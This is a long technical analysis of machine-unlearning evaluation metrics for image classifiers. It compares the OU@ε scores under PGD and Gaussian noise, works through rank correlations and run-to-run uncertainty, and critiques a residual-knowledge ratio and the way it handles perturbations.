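The choice of perturbation does not change which methods score best and worst on CIFAR-10. Spotter, Boundary Expand and DELETE come first, second and third under both PGD and noise, and NegGrad and Learn to Unlearn come last. The five methods in between change order, with Random Label dropping from fifth under PGD to eighth under noise and UNSC rising from sixth to fourth. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the five scores all lie between 0.14 and 0.18 under PGD and the tables do not show how much the scores varied over the three runs. However, Random Label's score is almost a third higher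 under noise, and that increase is larger than the spread of the five scores under PGD.

On CIFAR-100, the methods rank in nearly the same order under both perturbations, and only Boundary Shrink and SalUn change places. Almost any perturbation would have put Random Label, NegGrad, Boundary Shrink and SalUn at the bottom, because they had largely destroyed the model. Their accuracy on retained test images was between 11 and 18 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for the original model. The agreement on the other six methods is more informative, because five of them kept at least 73 percent accuracy and Learn to Unlearn kept 64 percent. All six have the same order under both perturbations, although Learn to Unlearn and DELETE are almost tied under PGD, at 0.2397 and 0.2405.

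For five methods, switching from PGD to noise shifts the score in opposite directions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Random Label, SalUn and Boundary Shrink score higher under noise than under PGD on CIFAR-10 and lower on CIFAR-100, while DELETE and UNSC do the reverse. An evaluator therefore could not predict the noise score from the PGD score without knowing more about the data and the state of the model. An evaluator also cannot tell from the published scores how often the noise moved forget images across the original model's boundary. If it did so often, the two probes tested similar regions, and their agreement is less surprising. Recording the original model's accuracy on both sets of images would answer this with almost no extra work.

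All the noise scores come from ResNet-18 on these two data sets. Ha and colleagues also tested Spotter on two small vision transformers, on a data set with more varied images, and on a face-recognition data set from which they removed 500 people, but report only PGD scores for those tests.

### How the score changes with ε

The PGD scores of the existing methods SalUn, DELETE and UNSC fell almost linearly as ε grew, but stayed roughly level when Ha and colleagues added Spotter to those methods. The researchers regard this pattern as evidence that the metric is reliable.

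Their explanation for the fall, that large perturbations move images deep into the retained classes, is plausible and fits the constructed example. As an image moves further into the region for cats, both models assign cat a probability closer to 1, so their outputs can differ less. The result also means that the gap between Spotter and the other methods depends on ε. The gap is close to its largest at 0.03, near the bottom of the range. An evaluator who set ε to 0.3 would report a smaller advantage for Spotter from the same models.

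Three PGD steps of 0.01 can move a pixel value by at most 0.03. If PGD starts at a random point within a limit of ε = 0.5 and takes steps this small, the result is mostly random noise with a slight push along the gradient. To compare worst-case perturbations of different sizes, the experiment has to use steps that grow with ε. The noise scores are for a single variance, so they don't show whether the scores also fall as the noise gets stronger.

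### The retrained model's poor score

With PGD on CIFAR-10, only NegGrad and Learn to Unlearn score worse than the retrained model's 0.2384. This would be strange by the usual standard. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025), for example, defines the goal of class unlearning as a model that behaves as if trained only on the retain set, and the retrained model meets that goal by construction.

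Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the masked softmax. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) illustrates the problem with three classes, A, B and C, where B is the class to be forgotten. A model trained only on A and C assigns most images of B to A, the more similar class, with high certainty. The original model was trained to separate B from both A and C, and for many images of B it gives C a higher probability than A. The masked softmax removes B's probability and rescales the other two, so C becomes the most probable class for those images, and the resulting boundary between A and C differs from the retrained model's. The paper's remedy is to tilt the rescaling so that classes similar to B receive more of its probability. With the tilt set to zero, this becomes the plain rescaling used in OU@ε.

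A second cause is that the retrained model was trained from scratch. Ha and colleagues point out that its decision surface, unlike those of the unlearned models, did not develop from the original model's parameters, and conclude that its score is not directly comparable with the unlearned models' scores. Two networks trained separately on identical data will also disagree somewhat on perturbed images. Training a second copy of the original model from scratch and scoring it against the first would show how much of the 0.2384 comes from this variation.

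Their more basic reply is that they do not use retraining as their standard, because it removes memorised examples but not the underlying knowledge of a class. This position is consistent, although one version of their paper calls the retrained model the gold standard when defining unlearning, and their conference slides plot the retrained model's CIFAR-100 score beside those of the unlearning methods. *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, by contrast, counts a change as collateral forgetting only if it harms a prediction that retraining would have preserved. A method that imitated retraining perfectly would have no collateral forgetting by that definition but would score poorly on OU@ε.

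The choice of perturbation also has one of its clearest effects on the retrained model. Its noise scores, 0.1912 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2218 on CIFAR-100, are lower than its PGD scores. Counting from the lowest score among all eleven models, it moves from ninth under PGD to seventh under noise on CIFAR-10, and from seventh to fourth on CIFAR-100. This can change an auditor's conclusion about whether a method alters the model more than retraining would. For Random Label and SalUn on CIFAR-10, and for Learn to Unlearn, DELETE and UNSC on CIFAR-100, the answer is no with PGD and yes with noise. Under noise, SalUn nearly ties with the retrained model (0.1946 against 0.1912), but DELETE scores clearly higher (0.2982 against 0.2218). In total, the answer reverses in five of 20 comparisons, even though the overall trends look consistent.

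### Whether Spotter merely fits the probe

Spotter has by far the lowest score on CIFAR-10, but Ha and colleagues designed it with this score in mind. Its training loss has three parts:

L = λ₁Lᵤ + (1 − λ₁)Lₒ + λ₂Lₛ

Lᵤ is the difference between the unlearned model's output and the original model's masked output on ordinary forget images. Lₒ is the same difference on forget images perturbed with three-step PGD. Lₛ measures how similar the features of the forget images are to one another. Lowering Lₛ scatters the features, which defends against an attack that rebuilds the forgotten class from the average features of a few examples. Lₒ is almost identical to OU@ε, with the same images, type of attack and target. The differences are that Lₒ uses the KL divergence instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and that the researchers generate the training perturbations separately from the test perturbations.

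Spotter does not train on noisy images, so its noise score is the fairer test. It scores slightly higher with noise than with PGD, at 0.0272 versus 0.0228 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0322 versus 0.0314 on CIFAR-100. Its noise score on CIFAR-10 is still less than a third of the score of Boundary Expand, the next-best method, so Spotter's advantage is not limited to the perturbation used in its training.

However, computing the score with noise cannot rule out that Spotter's advantage comes partly from fitting the reference. Both scores compare the unlearned model with the original model's masked output, and Spotter is trained towards exactly that output. The advantage might be smaller if the reference were the retrained model or the tilted target, and changing the perturbation would not reveal this.

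An experiment with different weights suggests that the target matters more than the PGD images. The table shows Spotter's PGD scores on CIFAR-10. With λ₁ = 1, training does not use the PGD images.

| Weight of the scattering loss, λ₂ | λ₁ = 1 (no PGD images) | λ₁ = 0.7 | λ₁ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0115 | 0.0094 | 0.0095 |
| 1 | 0.0485 | 0.0298 | 0.0197 |
| 2 | 0.1466 | 0.0433 | 0.0368 |

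In the first row, training towards the masked output on ordinary forget images alone gives a score of 0.0115, and PGD images improve it only slightly. They help much more with the scattering loss, because scattering the features disturbs the model and the PGD term limits the damage. Without the scattering loss, Spotter gives little protection against the rebuilding attack, which recovered over 99 percent accuracy on the forgotten class.

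*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) introduced DELETE, which is nearly the same method as Spotter with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0. Both train the model towards the original model's masked and rescaled output with the KL divergence, and neither uses PGD images. Yet DELETE scores 0.1216 in the comparison, about ten times the 0.0115 for this version of Spotter. Differences in training settings, such as the learning rate or the number of epochs, are the most likely cause. If so, tuning can change a method's score by more than the switch from PGD to noise does for any of the ten methods.

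Ha and colleagues also added Spotter's losses to each of the nine existing methods, which more broadly tests whether the losses are fitted to the probe. In 17 of the 18 cases across the two data sets, the PGD and noise scores either both improved or both failed to improve. The size of the change differed more between the two scores. For UNSC on CIFAR-10, Spotter reduced the PGD score from 0.1575 to 0.0089, a factor of nearly 18, and the noise score from 0.1275 to 0.0167, a factor of nearly 8.

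The exception is Boundary Expand on CIFAR-10. Adding Spotter improved its PGD score from 0.0958 to 0.0517 but worsened its noise score from 0.0914 to 0.1543. Boundary Expand has no unlearning loss of its own to combine with Spotter's, so the researchers fine-tuned the finished model for up to five epochs with λ₁ = 0. The only term protecting the retained classes was then the one on PGD images. The split in scores is what we would expect if the model had fitted to the PGD probe. However, the researchers treated Fisher in the same way, and its scores fell under both probes on both data sets.

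## Measuring how far two rankings agree

Ha and colleagues judged by eye that their PGD and noise scores follow the same trends. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when two scores put the methods in the same order, −1 when the orders are exactly reversed, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It uses only the order, so it doesn't matter if one probe gives higher scores overall. Ha and colleagues do not report a rank correlation, so the figures below are calculated from their published scores.

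### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho depends on how many places each method moves between the two rankings. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods, then, in the form given by *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The table applies this to the CIFAR-10 scores. Rank 1 is the lowest OU@ε, meaning the least damage.

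| Method | Rank under PGD | Rank under noise | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boundary Expand | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DELETE | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Boundary Shrink | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Random Label | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| UNSC | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| SalUn | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Fisher | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| NegGrad | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 18, and n(n² − 1) is 990, so ρ = 1 − 108/990 = 0.89.

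Kendall's tau counts pairs of methods instead. Ten methods form 45 pairs. A pair is concordant if both probes favour the same method and discordant, or reversed, if they favour different ones. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

On CIFAR-10, 40 pairs are concordant and five are reversed, so τ = 35/45 = 0.78. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes that the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, which is 11 percent here. *Signal and Noise* instead reports the share that agree, here 89 percent, because it is easier to interpret.

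Rho squares the differences in rank, so it gives extra weight to large moves. Random Label moves three places and accounts for 9 of the 18 in the sum of squared differences. Rho also tends to be higher than tau on the same data, so a rho of 0.89 in one paper does not by itself show closer agreement than a tau of 0.78 in another.

On CIFAR-100, only Boundary Shrink and SalUn swap ranks. The squared rank differences add up to 2, which gives ρ = 0.99, and the one reversed pair gives τ = 43/45 = 0.96.

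Chance is very unlikely to explain either result, since two unrelated orderings of ten methods have five or fewer reversed pairs only about once in 2,100 cases. But the two rankings should be related, because both come from applying the same formula to the same models. It is more useful to know where they differ and whether those differences would recur.

### Where the reversed pairs are

All five reversals on CIFAR-10 occur among the methods that PGD ranks fourth to eighth: Boundary Shrink, Random Label, UNSC, SalUn and Fisher. Ranking only these five gives ρ = 1 − 108/120 = 0.10. Five of their ten pairs are reversed, so τ = 0.

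The overall tau of 0.78 therefore reflects uneven agreement across the list. We would expect this value, on average, if the two probes agreed perfectly on the best three methods and the worst two and put the middle five in unrelated orders. Either probe will do for choosing between Spotter and NegGrad, but the two may give opposite answers for Random Label and UNSC.

The zero also needs careful interpretation, because correlations usually fall when scores span a narrow range and a small shift is enough to change their order. The PGD scores of the middle five methods span 0.031, about a tenth of the 0.316 spanned by all ten. Random Label's score therefore passes those of three other methods when it rises by 0.048 under noise, but a shift of that size would not have moved either of the two worst methods out of the bottom two.

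The narrow range is only part of the explanation. The middle five methods also seem more sensitive to the probe, since switching from PGD to noise changed their scores by 0.024 on average, compared with 0.009 for the other five. This comparison is somewhat unfair because we picked the middle five after seeing that they contained all the reversals. Any group chosen this way will show less agreement than a group chosen in advance.

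On CIFAR-100, 24 of the 45 pairs are easy because they compare one of the four methods that largely destroyed the model with one of the six that did not. Only one of the other 21 pairs is reversed, so the rankings still agree closely without the easy pairs.

Agreement on the best few methods matters more to many readers than either coefficient. The two probes' top-five lists have four methods in common on CIFAR-10 and all five on CIFAR-100. These counts can also look more certain than they are. Under noise, Boundary Expand ranks second on CIFAR-10, ahead of DELETE by 0.012, which is less than the noise gap in four of the five reversed pairs.

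### Ten methods are not a random sample

The usual confidence interval for a correlation assumes that the cases were drawn at random from a larger population. Ha and colleagues selected the ten methods, and several are closely related, such as SalUn and Random Label, or DELETE and Spotter. Related methods probably respond to a probe in similar ways, so these ten provide less evidence than ten independent methods would.

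The selection of methods also affects the correlation itself. If a researcher added five very poor methods to the CIFAR-10 comparison and both probes ranked them last in the same order, five pairs would still be reversed, but out of 105 instead of 45. Tau would rise from 0.78 to 0.90 and rho from 0.89 to 0.97, although the probes had not changed.

In real data, too, tau depends on which methods are compared. An earlier version of Ha and colleagues' paper also lists both scores for the nine existing methods with Spotter's losses added. Including these with the original ten gives 19 methods and 171 pairs. Tau then rises from 0.78 to 0.84 on CIFAR-10, with 13 reversed pairs, and falls from 0.96 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100, with ten reversed pairs. The difference between the two data sets shrinks from 0.18 to 0.04.

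Leaving out one method at a time is a simple way to check how much ρ depends on any single method. For the ten methods on CIFAR-10, ρ ranges from 0.85 to 0.97, and it is highest without Random Label, which is involved in three of the five reversals. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well language models predict the effects of changes at companies, reports a larger shift. Its ranking of 12 models correlated at ρ = 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but this fell to 0.73 when two of those changes, both at US banks, were left out.

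### Whether the reversals would happen again

An unlearning method gives a slightly different model each time, because training and unlearning both involve random choices. Ha and colleagues did not publish the spread between their three runs, so readers cannot tell whether the five reversals come from the perturbation or from chance.

The last column gives the largest standard deviation across runs, s, at which a reversal would count as real. If runs are independent and have equal spread, the difference between two methods' three-run averages has a standard error of s√(2/3). A common rule accepts a difference if it is more than two standard errors. For a reversal, the differences under PGD and under noise must both pass this test.

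| Better under PGD | Better under noise | Gap, PGD | Gap, noise | Largest s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Shrink | UNSC | 0.0140 | 0.0294 | 0.009 |
| Random Label | UNSC | 0.0014 | 0.0766 | 0.001 |
| Random Label | SalUn | 0.0103 | 0.0095 | 0.006 |
| Random Label | Fisher | 0.0186 | 0.0292 | 0.011 |
| SalUn | Fisher | 0.0083 | 0.0197 | 0.005 |

If scores typically vary by 0.01 from run to run, only the reversal between Random Label and Fisher would pass, and if they vary by 0.02, no reversal would.

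The second row shows why counting reversals can mislead. Random Label and UNSC are practically tied under PGD, so their order there means little. Under noise they are 0.077 apart, and the spread would have to be almost 0.05 to make that gap doubtful. The perturbation probably affects how the two methods compare, but it is more accurate to say that one is clearly worse under noise and they tie under PGD than to say that they change places. To test whether the perturbation matters, an evaluator can calculate the gap between the two methods under each probe for every run, then check whether the change in the gap is larger than its variation across runs.

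#### Repeating the right part of the experiment

More runs reduce the uncertainty, but it matters which part of the experiment the evaluator repeats. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) separates two sources of randomness. The training seed is a number that fixes the random choices made in training the original model, and the unlearning seed does the same for the method that then modifies it. The paper describes the usual practice as one training seed with several unlearning seeds, such as three, five or ten.

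With I original models and J unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average score is

σ²(training)/I + σ²(unlearning)/(I · J)

Increasing J does not reduce the first term. If both sources have a standard deviation of 0.01, the average of ten unlearning runs has a standard deviation of 0.0105 when all ten start from the same original model, and 0.0045 when each starts from a different one. When all methods start from the same original model, some of the training variation affects them equally and cancels out of the comparison, but the part that favours one method over another remains. Ha and colleagues describe three experiments but do not make clear whether they trained a new original model each time.

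An evaluator also cannot measure the spread for one method and assume it applies to the rest. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated unlearning of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with four random seeds. The confidence intervals were narrow for the first few unlearning steps, then widened steadily. If image classifiers behave similarly, methods that take more steps will have less certain scores.

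Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread well. For normally distributed scores, a standard deviation estimated from three runs has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate. With ten runs, the interval is 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

#### Reporting uncertain ranks

With enough runs, an evaluator can resample them with replacement several thousand times, averaging the scores and recalculating both rankings each time. This gives a range of ranks for each method, a range for the difference between its ranks under the two probes, and the frequency with which each pair of methods reverses order. Reporting that Random Label ranks between fourth and eighth under PGD would be more informative than reporting only that it ranks fifth.

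The evaluator should resample the runs behind both rankings. *RehearsalBench* provides an interval for its correlation of 0.92, but holds one of the two rankings fixed, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty in that ranking. The upper end of the interval is also 0.92, because a correlation near its maximum has much more room to fall than to rise. The models ranked fourth to eighth on real changes had nearly equal scores, and the model that moved most fell from second to fifth. Close scores in the middle of a list seem to make rankings unstable in quite different fields.

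The order of some pairs will remain uncertain after any practical number of runs. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, derives the expected tau between two independent benchmarks of the same size. The disagreement shrinks exponentially as the benchmarks grow, and in the limit it depends only on the two models that are hardest to tell apart. The hardest pair under PGD on CIFAR-10 is Random Label and UNSC. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.01, separating them would take about 400 runs of each method, so it is more sensible to call them tied under PGD. Five runs of each would be enough to separate Boundary Shrink and UNSC.

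#### A ceiling from each probe's agreement with itself

A tau of 0.78 between PGD and noise would look poor if PGD rankings from separate sets of runs usually agreed at 0.98, but as good as possible if they only agreed at 0.78. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which examines whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, calculates a similar ceiling by drawing two independent subsamples from the same benchmark, ranking the models on each and computing tau between the rankings. This tau is a ceiling because a different set of test questions cannot reasonably be expected to agree with the benchmark better than two samples of the benchmark agree with each other.

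For unlearning, the evaluator would split the runs in half and compute a PGD ranking and a noise ranking on each half. The agreement between the two PGD rankings, and between the two noise rankings, gives the ceiling. The fair comparison to this ceiling is the agreement between the PGD ranking from one half and the noise ranking from the other.

The published correlations instead compare both probes on the same unlearned models. If a method produced an unusually damaged model in one run, that model would probably score high on both probes, making the rankings look more alike. The PGD and noise rankings from the same models could therefore agree more closely than two PGD rankings from separate runs.

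### Comparing both rankings with damage to real images

Agreement between the probes doesn't show which is the better guide when they differ, so an evaluator needs a criterion that uses neither. Ha and colleagues provide one by testing the retained CIFAR-10 images closest to the forgotten class, at cutoffs of 2 percent (180 of the 9,000 retained test images), 5 percent and 10 percent. If the scores measure collateral damage, methods with a low OU@ε should keep more accuracy on these images.

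The rankings mostly agree. Counting high accuracy as good, Spearman's rho between accuracy on the 180 images and the PGD ranking is about 0.77, and for the noise ranking it is about 0.86. Spotter has the lowest OU@ε and the highest accuracy at all three distances. Ha and colleagues take the results to support using OU@ε in place of tests on retained data, and both correlations are consistent with that.

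The higher figure for noise is weak evidence that noise is the better probe. A difference of 0.09 in rho corresponds to a difference of about 15 in the sum of squared rank differences. A single method ranked four places off under PGD and correctly under noise would contribute 16. The accuracies are also uncertain, since some methods differ by only one to three images out of 180. The published accuracies for this group probably come from a single run, because each corresponds to a whole number of images, which would be unlikely for averages over three runs.

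Even if the ten methods were a random sample, the approximate 95 percent intervals would be 0.25 to 0.94 for PGD and 0.49 to 0.97 for noise. The two correlations share the same accuracies, so overlapping intervals don't show whether they differ. Williams's test, which accounts for the shared accuracies, gives a p-value of about 0.35, so a difference at least this large would be common if the probes were equally good. An evaluator would need more than 30 independent methods to establish a difference of this size.

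Noise's advantage over PGD also depends on which real images the evaluator uses. When the criterion is accuracy on all retained CIFAR-10 test images, rho is 0.68 for PGD and 0.67 for noise. On CIFAR-100, both values are high (0.95 for PGD and 0.98 for noise), mostly because the four methods that destroyed the model rank last on every measure. This criterion is less suitable for measuring damage near the forgotten class, but the results show that noise does not consistently predict real damage better than PGD does.

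Accuracy is an imperfect standard even for the nearest images. It changes only when a model's top prediction changes, while OU@ε also responds to smaller changes in the probabilities. Accuracy can also improve because the model can no longer mistake an image for the forgotten class after unlearning.

Ha and colleagues prefer PGD because it examines the region near the decision boundary more precisely. The correlations do not refute this. But a PGD image close to the boundary need not resemble any photograph, so a probe could reach the boundary more reliably and still be no better at predicting which real images a method will harm. The published results therefore give no reason to prefer PGD if the score is meant to stand in for accuracy on retained images. The correlations also cannot show which probe better measures how far unlearning has moved the boundary. For that purpose, it would be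 more useful for an evaluator to record how close each probe's images come to the boundary.

### A similar check with relearning step sizes

The same problem arises for scores that do not perturb the input. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* measures how slowly a model relearns the forget set. The researchers train the unlearned model on the forget set for 100 epochs and add up the shares of forget images it misclassifies after each epoch, so a higher total means slower relearning. The evaluator must choose a step size, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, much as ε controls how far PGD moves an image.

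The researchers calculated the score with step sizes of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. After sample unlearning, smaller steps raised the scores slightly and changed the ranks only slightly. The retrained model was slowest to relearn in nearly every configuration. Models unlearned with fine-tuning or SCRUB relearned fastest at every step size. Fine-tuning only continues training on the retain set, while SCRUB pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original model's.

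After class unlearning, the scores moved closer together as the steps became smaller, and at 10⁻⁶ they were almost indistinguishable. The researchers say the ranking stayed mostly the same, but they give no rank correlation, and a preserved order may not mean much when scores are this close. The scores probably converge because very small steps barely change the model within 100 epochs. A model that starts by misclassifying the whole forgotten class then keeps doing so, and every method's total approaches the same maximum of about 100. The score then mostly reflects how the model started and is a poor measure of relearning.

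Near ties also occur when scores cover a wide range. The supplement to *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* gives scores for eight models, from 4.32 for fine-tuning to 44.91 for the retrained model. Two variants of the paper's method tie at 31.05, and Random Label follows at 30.82. Almost any adjustment to the test could change the order of these three, but most adjustments would not close the gap between them and fine-tuning.

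Changing the type of update may matter more than changing its size. The researchers relearned the classifiers with plain gradient descent, and adding noise to the parameters during unlearning generally made relearning slower. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator, they had to use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each parameter. Adding noise then made relearning slightly faster, with scores of 524 against 538 for one base method and 525 against 530 for another. The researchers attribute the contrast to Adam, but the model, the task and the forgotten material also changed. Running Adam on the same classifiers would test whether the optimiser is responsible.

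## A residual-knowledge ratio whose verdict changes with the perturbation

OU@ε ranked unlearning methods similarly under PGD and Gaussian noise. The residual knowledge score used by Hsu and colleagues is less stable. Some methods appear to leave traces of the forget set under noise but not under PGD. The workshop paper *Are We Really Unlearning?* introduced the term "residual knowledge".

### The ratio and how to estimate it

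For a forget image x with true label y, residual knowledge is

r(x, y) = Pr[m(x′) = y] / Pr[a(x′) = y]

where m is the unlearned model, a is the retrained model and x′ is a randomly perturbed copy of x. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises altered copies more often than the retrained model does, which Hsu and colleagues treat as a privacy risk. They regard a ratio below 1 as more tolerable.

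To estimate the ratio, they make 100 perturbed copies of each forget image, give the same copies to both models, and divide one model's count of correct answers by the other's. The score for the whole forget set is the average of these ratios. The table shows some possible counts.

| Unlearned model, correct of 100 | Retrained model, correct of 100 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 1.5 | 30 |
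| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 50 | 0 | infinite | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

So a difference of two copies can produce a higher ratio than a difference of 30. Small counts also make the estimate unreliable. If the retrained model recognises 2 percent of all possible copies, there is a 13 percent chance that it recognises none in a sample of 100.

Averaging the ratios makes this worse, because a single image can dominate. Suppose the unlearned model recognises 90 of 100 copies of every forget image, while the retrained model recognises all 100 copies of 99 images but only 1 copy of the last. The average ratio is 1.79, which suggests leftover knowledge, although the unlearned model recognises fewer copies than the retrained model for 99 of the 100 images. Dividing the total counts instead gives 0.91.

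The ratio can equal 1 even when the two models differ, because they can recognise equally many copies without recognising the same ones. Hsu and colleagues write that it can equal 1 only if the models are identical. On CIFAR-10, a model unlearned with RURK, their own method, recognised 88.9 percent of the unperturbed forget images and the retrained model recognised 89.8 percent, so the ratio was close to 1. The two models still gave different labels to 15 percent of those images.

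### When the denominator is zero

In class unlearning, the retrained model was never trained on the forgotten label, so the denominator is zero for practically every image and the ratio fails even in simple cases. When Hsu and colleagues removed a whole class from CIFAR-10, the CF-k model still classified 99.9 percent of the unperturbed forget images correctly and the SSD model 34.7 percent, yet the ratio is infinite for both. The EU-k model classified none correctly, the same as the retrained model, but its ratio is undefined instead of 1.

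The researchers nevertheless report class-unlearning ratios for a reduced version of CIFAR-10, under noise, FGSM and PGD, and conclude that RURK suppresses residual knowledge better than EU-k. They do not explain how they handled zero denominators. On the unperturbed images, RURK still recognised 12.8 percent of the forgotten class and EU-k recognised none, so the conclusion probably depends partly on how they handled them.

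Adding 1 to both counts would avoid division by zero, but the result would depend on the number of copies. Counts of 50 and 0 out of 100 would give 51, and counts of 500 and 0 out of 1,000 would give 501, although the models behave the same way and their rates differ by 0.5 in both cases. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting retain and forget accuracy separately under FGSM and PGD and comparing them with the retrained network's. Its method, DAMP, kept forget accuracy at zero under both attacks, and the other methods were weak mainly on the retained classes.

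Zero denominators also affect sample unlearning. Without perturbation, all 100 copies of an image are identical, so the ratio exceeds 1 only if the unlearned model recognises all 100 and the retrained model recognises none. Hsu and colleagues report that no forget image had a ratio above 1 without perturbation. This conflicts with their accuracies, if those describe the same models. On the reduced CIFAR-10, NTK misclassified 7 of the 100 forget images, the retrained model misclassified 13, and the two models disagreed on 9. NTK must therefore have recognised six or seven images that the retrained model did not. The same calculation for the method NGD on the full CIFAR-10 gives between 96 and 150 of 2,000 images. The researchers' calculation probably drops images with a zero denominator, which removes the clearest cases of leftover knowledge.

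### The experiments with three perturbations

In their main experiments, Hsu and colleagues removed half of the training images of one class, so the retrained model could still recognize the class. They removed 100 images from small CIFAR-5, a reduced CIFAR-10 with five classes of 200 training images each. They removed 2,000 images from the full CIFAR-10, and half of a class of 1,300 photographs from ImageNet-100, a collection of larger images in 100 classes.

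They compared RURK with eleven existing methods on small CIFAR-5. Besides NTK, Fisher and SCRUB, these were:

- GD, which continues training on the retain set.
- NGD, which does the same but adds random noise to every update.
- GA, which raises the model's error on the forget set.
- NegGrad+, which raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.
- EU-k, which retrains the last layers from scratch on the retain set.
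- CF-k, which only fine-tunes those layers on the retain set.
- SSD, which shrinks parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set.
- CR, which estimates the influence of the forget images on the last layer and subtracts it in one step.

The retrained model for small CIFAR-5 is a doubtful reference because it had almost certainly seen the forget images. Hsu and colleagues first trained it on the full CIFAR-10, which contains small CIFAR-5, and then fine-tuned it on the retain set. This may have raised its success rate on perturbed copies and so lowered every ratio. In the class-unlearning experiment, the retrained model needed only one epoch to relearn the forgotten class on small CIFAR-5, but almost 13 on the full CIFAR-10, where they trained it from scratch. The faster relearning is consistent with a model that had seen the class before, although the data sets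 also differ in size.

#### How the researchers produced the perturbed images

Hsu and colleagues used torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks on image classifiers. Its noise function uses τ, the nominal size of the perturbation, as the standard deviation of the noise and does not shorten the result to length τ. The noise is therefore about 55τ long on CIFAR images, far outside the ball of radius τ in the definition of the score.

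FGSM's perturbation is also about 55τ long, which makes its comparison with the noise fairer. PGD's is at most that long, so the three perturbations are closer in length than those in the OU@ε comparison may have been. The same τ gives different lengths on different data sets, however. If the ImageNet-100 images have the usual 224 by 224 pixels, noise with standard deviation τ is about 388τ long.

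Drawing 100 copies makes little sense for FGSM. Without a random start, FGSM always produces the same image for the same target label. Small CIFAR-5 has only four wrong labels for each image, so 100 draws contain at most four different copies.

The paper's appendix lists the command for FGSM as the library's PGD function with a random start and a step of 2/255. With one such step at τ = 0.03, the random start would be about 0.96 long and the gradient step only 0.43, so the attack would consist mostly of noise. That could explain why FGSM and noise led to similar verdicts. But the researchers list FGSM and one-step PGD separately in a later experiment, so they probably used the proper FGSM function.

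#### The verdicts

On small CIFAR-5, most methods had ratios above 1 under both Gaussian noise and FGSM. Under ten-step PGD, only NTK, NGD and SCRUB are reported to still show residual knowledge. The ratios for GD, GA, NegGrad+, EU-k and CF-k stayed near 1 at all perturbation sizes, and SSD's stayed at exactly 1. An evaluator who used only PGD would have passed these six methods, including some that Gaussian noise would have flagged.

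The table compares the PGD verdicts with the share of unperturbed forget images each method recognised, averaged over three runs. The retrained model recognised 91.7 percent.

| Method | Forget images recognised | Verdict under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CF-k | 99.7% | near 1 |
| SCRUB | 98.7% | residual knowledge |
| NGD | 95.3% | residual knowledge |
| NTK | 93.0% | residual knowledge |
| SSD | 86.7% | near 1 |
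| EU-k | 80.0% | near 1 |
| GD | 77.3% | near 1 |
| NegGrad+ | 75.0% | near 1 |
| GA | 59.3% | near 1 |

Apart from CF-k, the PGD verdicts match ordinary forget accuracy. All methods with residual knowledge under PGD correctly classified more forget images than the retrained model did, and the other five classified fewer correctly. The noise verdicts match less well, because only four of the eleven existing methods correctly classified more unperturbed forget images than the retrained model, but most had ratios above 1 under noise. Noise may have harmed the retrained model more than the others, or a few images with very small denominators may have raised the average ratios.

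The description "near 1" is also imprecise. At very small τ, the perturbed images are almost identical to the originals, so GA's ratio should be close to 59.3/91.7, or about 0.65.

For the full CIFAR-10, Hsu and colleagues discuss the individual methods only under noise. GD and CF-k kept high ratios similar to the original model's, while GA and SSD had ratios below 1 even without noise because they misclassified more than 60 percent of the forget images. The ratios for NGD, NegGrad+, EU-k and SCRUB followed roughly the same curve as RURK's, which stayed near 1 at small τ and fell below 1 at larger τ. RURK's ratio also behaved this way under FGSM and PGD. On ImageNet-100, they tested four methods with noise alone, and GD again kept residual knowledge. The evidence that verdicts change with the perturbation therefore comes from a single forget set of 100 small images.

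### The recognition rates behind the ratios

Hsu and colleagues publish accuracies on perturbed images for some methods, but only for Gaussian noise. The table shows the share of perturbed copies each model recognised, calculated from their error rates. The last column divides each model's share by the retrained model's, whereas the researchers use an average of ratios.

| Data set and model | No noise | τ = 0.0125 | τ = 0.0314 | Relative to retrained at τ = 0.0314 |
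|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-5, original | 100.0% | 99.5% | 86.4% | 1.26 |
| Small CIFAR-5, retrained | 87.0% | 85.0% | 68.8% | 1 |
| Small CIFAR-5, NTK | 93.0% | 90.1% | 78.8% | 1.15 |
| Small CIFAR-5, Fisher | 91.0% | 84.3% | 53.3% | 0.77 |
| Small CIFAR-5, RURK | 86.0% | 81.2% | 58.8% | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 100.0% | 99.4% | 83.4% | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | 89.8% | 85.2% | 73.3% | 1 |
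| CIFAR-10, NGD | 86.4% | 49.9% | 9.1% | 0.12 |
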